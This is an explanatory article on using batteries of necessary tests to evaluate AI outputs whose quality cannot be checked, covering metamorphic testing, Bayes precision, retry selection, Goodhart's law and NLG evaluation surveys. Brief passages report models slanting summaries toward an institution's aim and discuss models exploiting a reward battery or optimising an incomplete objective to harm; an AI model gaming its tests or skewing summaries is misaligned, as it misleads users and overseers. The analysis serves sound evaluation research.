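# Necessary-but-insufficient tests as proxies for properties of AI outputs that cannot be checked

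## Properties that cannot be checked and the tests that stand in for them

Evaluators of AI systems often want to know something about an output that nobody can check directly, such as whether a forecast is right or a summary is faithful to its source. They usually choose several tests that any good output must pass and treat an output that passes them all as good, although a bad output may pass too. Software testers have done this since the 1970s, and it has become a common way to evaluate language models.

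Take a council officer who must decide by the afternoon whether to fund an exercise scheme to prevent falls among care-home residents. A 180-page evaluation of the scheme exists. She has no time to read it, so she asks a language model for a summary and receives this:

> The evaluation, led by Dr Helen Marsh, followed the scheme for one year in 20 care homes. Falls in those homes dropped from 500 to 410. Staff rated the training 4.3 out of 5. The scheme cost £210 per resident.

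She can still test the summary without reading the report. A search of the file finds Marsh's name on the title page and the numbers 500, 410, 4.3 and £210 in the tables on falls, staff ratings and cost. No two sentences of the summary contradict each other. She could also look for a passage supporting each sentence, and she would find one every time. But page 112 of the report shows that falls also dropped from 400 to 328 in 20 comparison homes that did not run the scheme. Both drops are 18 per cent, and Marsh concludes that the scheme had no measurable effect. The summary leaves this out, so it will lead the officer to fund the scheme even though every statement in it is true.

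The case is invented, but summaries with the same defect are easy to find. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made from 100 news articles by copying only sentences or parts of sentences. Such text automatically passes the officer's tests on names and figures, but the raters found at least one problem in 30.3 per cent of the summaries. One article described an Indian army team that planned to clear rubbish from Mount Everest, and mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the top. One system joined fragments of this article so that the climbers seemed to have died cleaning up. The 30.3 per cent includes much milder faults, chiefly pronouns and similar words that had lost their referent (15.4 per cent of summaries). The 4.9 per cent that misled by selection or general impression, with no such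 broken links between sentences, are closest to the care-home case. The two systems with the most problems picked the text that overlapped most with a human-written summary, and the system with the fewest took the first three sentences of the article.

Those systems could only copy, but current models write their own sentences and so have more ways to mislead with true material. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, to 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4. Each model wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and one on behalf of an institution with an aim such as raising enrolment. The aim rarely changed which facts the models included, but it moved favourable facts forward and changed the wording, in the way that "just $8,900" differs from a maximum of $8,900. A check on names and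 figures would not detect these changes. The experiment gives little evidence of how often models omit something vital from a long source, because a summary has room for all six facts, whereas a summary of 180 pages must leave nearly everything out. Similarly, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) finds that misleading headlines rarely change the topic of the full story and instead distort its perspective or implication.

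Omission is particularly hard to test for, because a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to inspect. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of summaries, one complete and the other missing a single fact, and measured how well automatic methods told them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of eight existing methods scored 0.640, though several of the eight were local re-creations of the published tools. The paper's new method changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. It scored 0.825 with the best of four models. A simpler version scored between 0.713 and 0.779, but only between 0.591 and 0.624 after a correction for its sensitivity to wording. The method also needs someone to name the missing fact in advance, so the council officer, who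 does not know that the comparison homes exist, could not use it to find that omission.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The *target property* is what the evaluator wants to know about an output but cannot check directly. In the example, it is whether the summary leaves its reader with the conclusions that the report supports. A *necessary condition* holds for every output that has the target property, and a *sufficient condition* holds only for outputs that have it. Matching figures are necessary for a faithful summary but, as the care-home case shows, not sufficient. Matching word for word an abstract that Marsh wrote and checked herself would be sufficient but not necessary, since many other summaries could be faithful.

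A *battery* is a set of tests that an evaluator applies together. A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that stands in for the target property, whether it is the result of one test or the joint result of a battery. A *false pass* is an output that passes a test but lacks the target property, and a *false rejection* is an output that has the property but fails the test.

Suppose the summary had said that falls dropped from 500 to 140. Every faithful summary gets its figures right and this one does not, so it is not faithful, however well it does on the other tests. Passing the test would not prove that a summary is faithful, because unfaithful summaries may also have matching figures. The officer would learn only that the summary is free of the errors the test would have caught.

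Adding tests rules out more errors, and passing all of them is necessary as long as passing each one is. Passing all of them is sufficient only if no bad output can do so. For some problems, a short proof establishes this. When a program sorts a list, for example, the output must be in order and contain the same entries as the original, and any output that meets both conditions is correct. Nobody has a comparable set of conditions for a faithful summary or good advice, and adding more tests does not by itself produce one.

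### Four reasons why a property cannot be checked

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of software testing for language models, says the right output may be "unknown, ambiguous, or prohibitively expensive to obtain". An answer may be unknown because it lies in the future or because finding it exceeds the evaluator's ability. Counting these separately gives four reasons why an output may not be checkable against the right answer.

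Some tasks have no reference answer. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) studied one such task, giving advice to people with personal problems, where many different replies may help equally well. Evaluators of such text often score attributes like sensibleness and specificity, but the paper points out that these are often not enough to guarantee that the text succeeds at its task. The study instead had people compare each model's advice with the most popular human advice. T5, a model that at the time outscored humans on a standard language-understanding benchmark, won that comparison in 14.5 per cent of 200 cases. Newer models have long overtaken T5, but its results illustrate how much a proxy score can differ from performance on the task itself.

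An evaluator can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but a person who has to act on the forecast cannot wait. For some predictions, the outcome never becomes known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) mentions the prediction that a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify if the court has jailed the suspect.

The evaluator may also be less able than the model. Chess programs play far better than any human. A human can see who won a game but cannot tell which of the winner's moves were mistakes. Fluri and colleagues chose chess as a present-day stand-in for the harder case of models that surpass people in forecasting or legal judgement.

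Finally, checking may take too much time or money. The council officer could read the report, but she has no afternoon to spare. On a larger scale, a company would have to pay people to label millions of outputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that when a task permits several good answers, the labellers may not agree on what counts as correct, so a property that is expensive to check may also lack a reference answer.

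These differences affect how much an evaluator can learn about the battery of tests. If cost is the only obstacle, the evaluator can pay for a full check of, say, 50 summaries and count the false passes among them. With forecasts, the evaluator can make the same count after the event. If the model is more able than every available judge, or if no right answer exists, the evaluator cannot check a sample this way, and trusting the battery means relying on experience from easier cases. Fluri and colleagues draw this distinction in their own work, which concerns answers beyond human knowledge, not ones that are "merely expensive to obtain".

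### The test oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A *test oracle* is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of a program, and the *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling the two apart for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. In the survey's notation, G(a) means that behaviour *a* is correct, and D(a) means that the oracle accepts it. An oracle is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), which makes acceptance necessary for correctness, and sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), which makes it sufficient. Usage varies across the literature. For example, Fluri and colleagues call a check sound if its every violation is a real error, which the survey calls completeness.

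Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is impractical to confirm that a route is the shortest; the only easy check is that its links exist. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. The tester therefore runs the program twice, with the end points swapped. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong. A rule like this, which connects several inputs and their outputs, is called a *metamorphic relation*. Later researchers applied the idea to AI models under the name of consistency checks.

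A follow-up run can expose a fault even when the first answer was right. Chen and colleagues describe a search program with an error in one line. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly returns position 6. Follow-up searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, reveal the error.

Agreement between results proves less than disagreement, because an incorrect program can also produce results that agree. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, a correct program for eˣ gives two results whose product is 1 for the inputs 0.3 and −0.3. A program that computes 2ˣ by mistake also gives a product of 1, as does one that returns 1 for every input.

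### When the test itself is wrong

Someone needs a way to test whether an output meets a necessary condition, and that test can be wrong in both directions. The officer required the summary's figures to match the report's, and she tested this with a text search. A faithful summary saying that falls dropped by 18 per cent in both groups of homes would fail the search if the report gave only the counts. A summary saying that falls dropped from 500 to 328 would pass, even though those numbers come from different rows of the report's table.

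A failed test is conclusive only if its implementation can be trusted. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, which failed 18 per cent of them on average. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" to the original wording and "entailment" to a paraphrase, so one of the two answers had to be wrong. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, and Terragni later reported that only about 62 per cent were real faults. In the others, the automatic paraphrase had often changed the meaning, or the program that compared the two answers had misjudged whether they agreed. The requirement that a true paraphrase should not change the answer is as good a necessary condition as language allows, but more than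 a third of the failures checked were false alarms.

Human review is also an unreliable fallback. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment on a tool that infers the rules a program obeys from how it runs. Human reviewers misclassified half of the incorrect rules the tool proposed for a set of Java programs.

When a condition is too loose for an ordinary program to check, evaluators increasingly use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to decide whether an output meets a criterion. Giannouris and colleagues used one to decide whether a sentence favoured the institution's aim, and audited its verdicts by hand. This audit was a small *meta-evaluation*, an evaluation of a *metric*, usually done by comparing the metric's scores with human judgements. A metric is an automatic procedure that scores outputs for some quality.

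Developers also use such scores in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase a score called the *reward*. If a battery of tests supplies that score, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a correct one.

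## Theory: what a passed battery shows and how selection weakens it

A pass raises the probability that an output is right, by an amount that depends on the share of all outputs that are right, the share of right outputs that pass, and the share of wrong outputs that pass.

Write R for a right output, meaning one that has the target property, W for a wrong one, and A for an output that passes all the tests. P(A|R) is the probability that an output passes if it is right. Right outputs that pass make up a share P(R) · P(A|R) of all outputs, and false passes make up a share P(W) · P(A|W). Nothing else passes, so the proportion of right outputs among those that pass is

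P(R|A) = P(R) · P(A|R) / [P(R) · P(A|R) + P(W) · P(A|W)]

This is Bayes' rule, and the proportion on the left is the *precision* of the battery.

Suppose the council officer's department collects 1,000 machine-written summaries, of which 600 are faithful and 400 are not, and applies three tests. Every faithful summary passes all three. Of the unfaithful ones, 30 per cent pass the check on names and figures, 40 per cent pass the search for supporting passages, and 50 per cent pass the check for contradictions. If false passes are independent, these rates stay the same when the tests are applied in sequence, so 120 unfaithful summaries remain after the first test, 48 after the second and 24 after the third. Of the 624 summaries that pass all three tests, 600 are faithful, a precision of 96.2 per cent.

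But the false passes may overlap. In the extreme case, the 120 unfaithful summaries with matching figures also have supporting passages and no contradictions. The other two tests then reject only summaries that the check on figures would also reject, and precision is 600/720, or 83.3 per cent. The pass rates of the individual tests are the same in both cases. They could also be the same if no unfaithful summary passed all three tests, which would make precision 100 per cent.

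Tests that check the same thing are likely to miss some of the same errors. All three of these tests check what a summary states, so a summary that misleads only by omission passes them all. If 40 of the 400 unfaithful summaries are of this kind, precision cannot exceed 600/640, or 93.8 per cent, even if the department adds a hundred more tests of what the text states. To measure the overlap, an evaluator has to run every test on outputs already known to be wrong and count how many pass them all, rather than multiply the separate rates.

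Now suppose each test mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of faithful summaries, independently of the others. A faithful summary passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so 14.3 per cent of them are lost. If false passes are also independent, about 514 faithful and 24 unfaithful summaries remain, and precision falls only from 96.2 to 95.5 per cent. The main harm is the loss of 86 faithful summaries, which has little effect on precision. An extra imperfect test raises precision only if, among the outputs that have passed so far, it passes right ones at a higher rate than wrong ones.

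Dividing the rule for right outputs by the rule for wrong ones gives a form that is easier to use:

P(R|A) / P(W|A) = [P(R) / P(W)] · [P(A|R) / P(A|W)]

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that an output is right by 1/0.06, raising them from 600 to 400 to 25 to 1. The multiplier depends on the tests, while the starting odds depend on the outputs. If the department turned to harder reports, of which the model summarised only 10 per cent faithfully, the same three tests would give a precision of 64.9 per cent if false passes were independent and 27.0 per cent if they overlapped completely. Precision measured on easy material is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard material.

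### When necessary tests become jointly sufficient

For some mathematical functions, researchers have proved that a few necessary tests leave almost no room for a wrong program. The standard example comes from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Take a program f that receives a string of n bits and returns one bit. It is *linear* if, for all inputs x and y,

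f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y)

where ⊕ adds bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Every linear function of this kind looks at some fixed set of positions in the string and reports whether the number of 1s there is odd. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of positions, hence 2ⁿ linear functions.

The linearity test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x ⊕ y, and accepts if the output on x ⊕ y equals the XOR of the outputs on x and y. A linear function always passes. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls this test the unofficial beginning of property testing, the study of how to judge a very large object from a few random queries.

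*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) proves the surprising converse, that if a program passes with probability at least 1 − ε, some linear function agrees with it on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs. For each set S of positions, let d(S) be the share of inputs on which the program differs from the linear function for S, and let a(S) = 1 − 2d(S). By Fourier analysis, the squares of all the numbers a(S) add up to 1, and the program passes the test with probability ½ + ½ Σ a(S)³. The sum of cubes is at most the largest a(S) times the sum of squares, and since the squares sum to 1, it is at most the largest a(S). So if the probability of passing is at least 1 − ε, the largest a(S) is at least 1 − 2ε, and for that set d(S) is at most ε.

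A program close to a linear function also rarely fails the test. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states that the failure rate is proportional, up to constant factors, to the program's distance from the nearest linear function when that distance is small. An evaluator can therefore estimate the distance by repeating the test and counting failures.

Repetition works here because the tester draws fresh random inputs for each round, which makes the rounds independent. If a bad program passes one round with probability at most s, it passes t rounds with probability at most sᵗ, as *Lower bounds for adaptive linearity tests* (2008) notes. In the example of the 1,000 summaries, the department could only assume independence, because it depended on which mistakes the model makes. Running the same search for figures on the same summary ten times would give no new information.

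The linearity test does not show which linear function a passing program is close to. A program that should compare bits 1 and 3 but compares bits 1 and 2 passes every time, and so does a program that always returns 0. O'Donnell and Tan show how to repair a program that has a few scattered errors. To find the value at x, one picks a random y and computes f(y) ⊕ f(x ⊕ y), which matches the nearby linear function with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If that function is not the intended one, the repair makes the program follow the wrong function more consistently.

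To settle which function it is, the tester needs another condition, one that depends on the function intended. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how Blum and colleagues do this for remainders. Suppose a program should return the remainder of x after division by 7. It faces two tests:

- The linearity test requires the result for x + y to equal the sum of the results for x and y, with 7 subtracted if the sum reaches 7.
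- The neighbour test requires the result for x + 1 to be one more than the result for x, with 6 followed by 0.

A program that returns the remainder of 2x passes the linearity test on all inputs. For example, it returns 6, 1 and 0 for 3, 4 and 7, as linearity requires. But it fails the neighbour test everywhere, because its result rises by 2 at each step. A program that returns the remainder of x + 5 passes the neighbour test everywhere and fails the linearity test everywhere. Only the correct function passes both tests on all inputs. Each test therefore rejects any incorrect program that passes the other, which is the opposite of complete overlap.

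In practice the tester samples inputs and tolerates a few errors. For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a version that passes any program wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails any program wrong on at least 1 in 16, each with a probability the tester can choose. Programs in between may pass or fail. For a probability of 99 per cent, his formulas require about 6,900 rounds of the linearity test and 192 of the neighbour test, however large the numbers to be multiplied. Passing both tests is close to a sufficient condition for being right on most inputs, because of a proof that only the correct function satisfies both equations.

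In *Oracle-Checker Scheme for Evaluating a Generative Large Language Model*, Zeng, Wang and Ibbetson (2024) applied the linearity test to language. They asked a model to extract the entities in a sentence, such as people and places, replaced random selections of them with synonyms, and checked whether the model's answers for the altered sentences satisfied linearity. A pass suggests that the wording of one entity does not affect how the model treats the others. It does not establish that the model extracted the entities a reader would want, because a model that reliably picked out the verbs and their synonyms would also pass.

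The paper also illustrates how easily one can misread a pass. A function that differs from every linear function on a tenth of inputs fails each round with probability at least 0.24, so it survives ten rounds with probability at most 0.76¹⁰, or 6.4 per cent. Zeng and colleagues conclude that after ten passes the function is within a tenth of linear "with probability roughly 0.936". But 93.6 per cent is the chance that ten rounds would expose a function that far from linear. The probability that a function which passed is close to linear also depends on how common bad functions were among those tested. If nine in ten differed from linear on a tenth of inputs and the rest were exactly linear, the guaranteed probability that a function which passed is linear would be only 63 per cent, by Bayes' rule.

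### What tests on some inputs show about the rest

The linearity test supports a claim about most inputs. People often want to make a stronger claim, such as that a model can add or that it always obeys a formatting rule. Such a claim is false if the model fails on any input. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that in general no evaluation from outside can establish it.

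Their theorem has definite assumptions. The inputs are strings of n bits, and f(x) = 1 means that the model fails on input x. The evaluator knows only that a circuit of at most s logic gates computes f, where s is at least some constant times n and n is large. She can query any inputs she likes, at random or in the light of earlier answers, but cannot look inside the model. After at most T queries, she must estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, and whatever the function f, her estimate must be good enough with probability at least 2/3. The theorem states that no method can do this if

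T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

In the proof, a fair coin toss decides whether the model never fails or fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random place. A small circuit can produce such a block because it only has to compare the input x with two fixed numbers. The evaluator's T queries hit the block with probability at most 1/4. If they miss it, she sees only successes, as she would if the model never failed, so she has to give the same estimate in both cases. The true failure counts, 0 and 2M + 1, are too far apart for any estimate to be within M of both. She is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 allowed.

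There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. By the inequality, 137 million queries are too few to estimate the number of failures to within 1,000. For an exact count, even querying a quarter of all possible inputs is not enough.

The evaluator in this theorem is better placed than the council officer, because she learns correctly from each query whether the model failed. She can miss failures only on inputs she did not try, whereas a battery of imperfect tests can also produce false passes on the inputs it covers. However, the theorem concerns a strict standard. Around 2,000 failures among a trillion inputs hardly matter to users whose questions arrive at random, and a random sample estimates a failure *rate* well without any assumption about the model. The failures do matter if someone deliberately searches for them, or if a single one would be a disaster.

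The theorem does not conflict with the linearity test, which tolerates errors on a small share of inputs and would also miss 2,000 in a trillion. Wu and colleagues note that their result does not apply to linear functions of bits. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some linear function and can check individual answers, 20 random inputs will expose a wrong function with a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent. To rely on such a test, she needs a reason why any fault must affect many inputs. Nobody has found one for language models in general. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks, but their theorem covers only circuits.

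Even an average failure rate applies only to the population that was sampled. Wu and colleagues show that estimating the rate for m unrelated populations takes on the order of m times as many samples as for one, because results from one give no information about another. If the populations overlap enough, a single well-chosen sample is enough for all of them. A battery's false-pass rate measured on one kind of output may therefore not hold for another, and evaluators can change the kind of output they get without noticing.

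### Retrying until something passes

One common way to change it is to ask the model for another draft whenever one fails. Suppose half the problems are easy for the model, with 90 per cent of drafts right, and half are hard, with 2 per cent right. Suppose also that drafts are independent of one another, and that the battery passes every right draft and 6 per cent of wrong ones, the joint rate in the example with independent false passes.

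Suppose there are 500 easy and 500 hard problems, with one draft for each. On the easy problems, all 450 right drafts pass, as do 3 of the 50 wrong ones. On the hard problems, all 10 right drafts pass, as do about 29 of the 490 wrong ones. About 32 of the 492 drafts that pass are therefore wrong, or 6.6 per cent using unrounded counts. The other 508 problems get no answer.

If the same model now retries until a draft passes the same tests, every problem eventually gets an answer. For an easy problem, a single draft is right and passes with probability 0.9 and is a false pass with probability 0.1 · 0.06 = 0.006, so the returned answer is wrong with probability 0.006/0.906, or 0.7 per cent. For a hard problem, the corresponding figures are 0.02 and 0.98 · 0.06 = 0.0588, so the returned answer is wrong with probability 0.0588/0.0788, or 74.6 per cent. Across both halves, 37.6 per cent of passing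 answers are wrong.

| Drafts allowed per problem | Right answers | Wrong answers that pass | No answer | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 32 | 508 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 539 | 129 | 332 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 568 | 212 | 220 | 27.2% |
| No limit | 624 | 376 | 0 | 37.6% |

Even when the model had only one try, a draft that passed on a hard problem was wrong 74.6 per cent of the time. But most drafts on hard problems failed, so these problems supplied only 8 per cent of the passing answers. Most hard problems in effect went unanswered, which limited the number of wrong answers that passed. Unlimited retries remove that protection, and hard problems then supply half of the passing answers.

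The third column, divided by the number of problems, gives the *pass-but-wrong rate*, which is the share of all problems for which the returned output passes every test and is still wrong. It rises from 3.2 to 37.6 per cent, while the share of problems answered correctly rises from 46.0 to 62.4 per cent. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who can easily discard bad answers may want the extra 164 right ones, but the council officer would probably prefer no summary to a misleading one.

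Anyone who sees only the final answer also misses a useful piece of evidence, the number of drafts it took. In this example, an answer has a 93.4 per cent chance of being right if it passed on the first attempt, 65.3 per cent if it passed on the second, and 33.3 per cent if it passed on the third. A system could record the count, or stop after one or two failures. The exact figures assume that drafts are independent. If a model kept producing the same wrong answer to a problem, and the tests always gave the same verdict on it, retrying would do less harm and less good.

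### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Retrying is a mild form of selection, since it keeps the first draft that passes. A developer can select harder by choosing the best-scoring of a thousand drafts, or by training the model to score well. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once the measure becomes the goal. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when a government uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a measure M, and admits whatever reaches a threshold, M ≥ c. This describes a battery if M is the number of tests passed and c is the total number of tests. The paper analyses one measure at a time and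 remarks that several measures follow similar dynamics.

The *regressional* variant requires only random error. If M equals G plus noise, an output with a very high M probably has both a high G and noise that raised its score. Suppose a summary's quality and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A summary that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. The best-scoring summary out of a thousand will usually fall further short of its score than a summary picked at random. False passes in the retry example are a pass/fail version of this effect, because each further draft is another chance for a wrong answer to pass by luck.

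*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to deal with, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the evaluator's expectations but does not show her which summaries scored high by luck.

The harm random error can do depends on how often large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as selection becomes more extreme. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. With a long tail, huge gaps are rare but not negligible, and the very highest scores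 may come mostly from them. For a battery, it therefore matters how bad an output can be and still get full marks, as well as how often the tests make a mistake.

In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to outputs unlike those used to check the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The evaluator may have fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built to measure. Word overlap with a human-written summary may be a textual example. It may well correlate with better content among ordinary summaries, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the two systems that selected for it had the most problems. Discounting the measure for noise does not help here, because the evidence for the discount also comes from ordinary outputs.

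The *causal* variant arises when the evaluator intervenes on something that was correlated with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case is a teacher who changes the grades, which raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. A well-meaning evaluator can do the same to a battery. Suppose the officer's department adds a step that replaces every figure in a summary that isn't in the report with the closest one that is. Every summary then passes the check on figures, so the check no longer helps distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

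In the *adversarial* variant, someone with a different goal exploits the tests. Suppose the company that sells the exercise scheme knows which tests the council applies. It can produce a hundred summaries that pass them and submit the one that makes the scheme look best. The tests did not favour the company before, but the passing summaries that reach the officer now tend to favour its scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more corrupt it becomes.

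They treat incentives as a separate, adversarial case, named after a perhaps untrue story from colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator gives the agent an incentive to raise a measure, in addition to the agent's existing goals, and the agent raises it in a way the regulator had not considered. Training a language model with a battery as the reward works the same way, and training reinforces an error particularly easily when it recurs across many outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure this case because its models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

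These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. More or better tests reduce noise. An evaluator has to guard against extremal failures by limiting how hard she selects or by fully checking a sample of the selected outputs. Tests that an adversary does not know in advance help at least until the adversary learns them.

### Objectives that leave something out

A battery may also lack a test for something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an objective with such a gap eventually does harm. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 rules out states s that have too much of everything. A machine receives an objective that mentions only some of the attributes and moves the world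 step by step towards the objective's highest value.

Their main example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because the other two are harder to measure.

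Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The objective can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start. An evaluator who watched only the first half of this process would have concluded that the objective worked.

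The first theorem in the paper is general. If the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the machine could lower one a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. The damage can be moderate, as in the example, where the minimum is in effect 0 because the constraint uses squares and a negative value would also use up resources.

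For the stronger result, that utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, the paper gives conditions:

- The objective is fixed, rises with each attribute it mentions, and omits at least one that matters.
- The machine pursues it to the limit.
- For every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
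- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. If it fails, a machine can optimise some incomplete objective to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. In a typical case where the condition holds, each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it requires, the more of it there already is.

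These conditions fit some uses of a battery better than others. In a summary, the resource constraint is limited space. If a score goes up with every supported figure, each added figure takes room from something the score ignores, such as the result in the comparison homes. With a plain pass/fail battery, the pressure stops once an output passes everything. The theorem then does not apply, because it requires an objective that always rewards more, though the model may still happen to leave that result out. There is also a limit to how bad a summary can be, although a decision based on it may be much worse.

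Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective matches the person's utility for the attributes it includes. But this is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. The second is to revise the objective as things change, so that it includes the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility per unit of resources spent on them. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to include the first two. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop or change the objective.

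Revision guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it can be wasteful, it might sacrifice a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone intervened, and in the worst case the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Revision also requires the designers to know the state of the omitted attributes. For a summary, somebody would have to read the report from time to time.

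## Surveys of practice: the criteria used to judge generated text and how they are combined

Research papers on text generation record which tests evaluators choose when they cannot check an output directly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, counted these choices in 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences, covering 2020 to 2025. Three language models read each paper and answered whether it dealt with generating text and whether it evaluated the results with automatic metrics, with LLM judges, or with people. The researchers took the majority answer and had a fourth model check the details against the paper. They then removed tasks such as programming and mathematics, where running the code or comparing the final answer shows whether an output is right, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks. That left 3,334 papers, mostly on dialogue,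 translation, summarisation and question answering.

People also read 110 of the papers. They agreed with the models in 95 per cent of cases on whether a paper used LLM judges and 90 per cent on whether it used human evaluation, but only 77 per cent on whether it was about generating text. Most of the models' errors were false positives, so the counts are more likely to be too high than too low.

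About 95 per cent of the 3,334 papers used automatic metrics. Human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent over the period, while LLM judges rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025. But LLM judges have not simply replaced people, since papers that used them were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers that didn't, after adjusting for year, task and conference. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) also finds that the share of papers using human evaluation has fallen in work on long texts, because the total number of such papers has grown faster than the number that use human raters.

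Yang and colleagues found 7,418 different names for criteria and sorted them into 117 categories. Human raters most often judged fluency (806 papers), relevance to the input (805), factual truth (778), correctness (694) and coherence (630). These counts appear to include papers on the tasks removed later. The three most common criteria for LLM judges were correctness, factual truth and relevance. Their ten most common criteria included usefulness and the absence of toxic content, but not fluency.

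Most of these criteria are plausible necessary conditions for a good text, but it is often unclear which of them an automatic metric is supposed to measure. Two annotators examined 183 uses of metrics in 50 papers, and both found a stated criterion for only 21 per cent of these uses. The figure was 12 per cent for BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. Among the papers that did state what BLEU was meant to measure, one used it for coherence, another for retention of content and a third for relevance.

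A survey of this kind shows which criteria researchers think are worth checking. It cannot show whether outputs that do well on those criteria have the target property, because nobody judges the outputs again by other means. The surveyed papers seldom show this either. Of the 679 that used an LLM judge, 254 compared its verdicts with human ones, usually on a single criterion. Such a comparison may show that the judge recognises fluent text as people do, but not that a text which is fluent, relevant and coherent is also good.

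### Style transfer and its trivial solutions

Text style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style, such as turning casual English into formal English, without changing its meaning. Researchers usually test whether the output has the new style, preserves the content and is fluent. All three are necessary, and a useless rewrite can meet any two of them.

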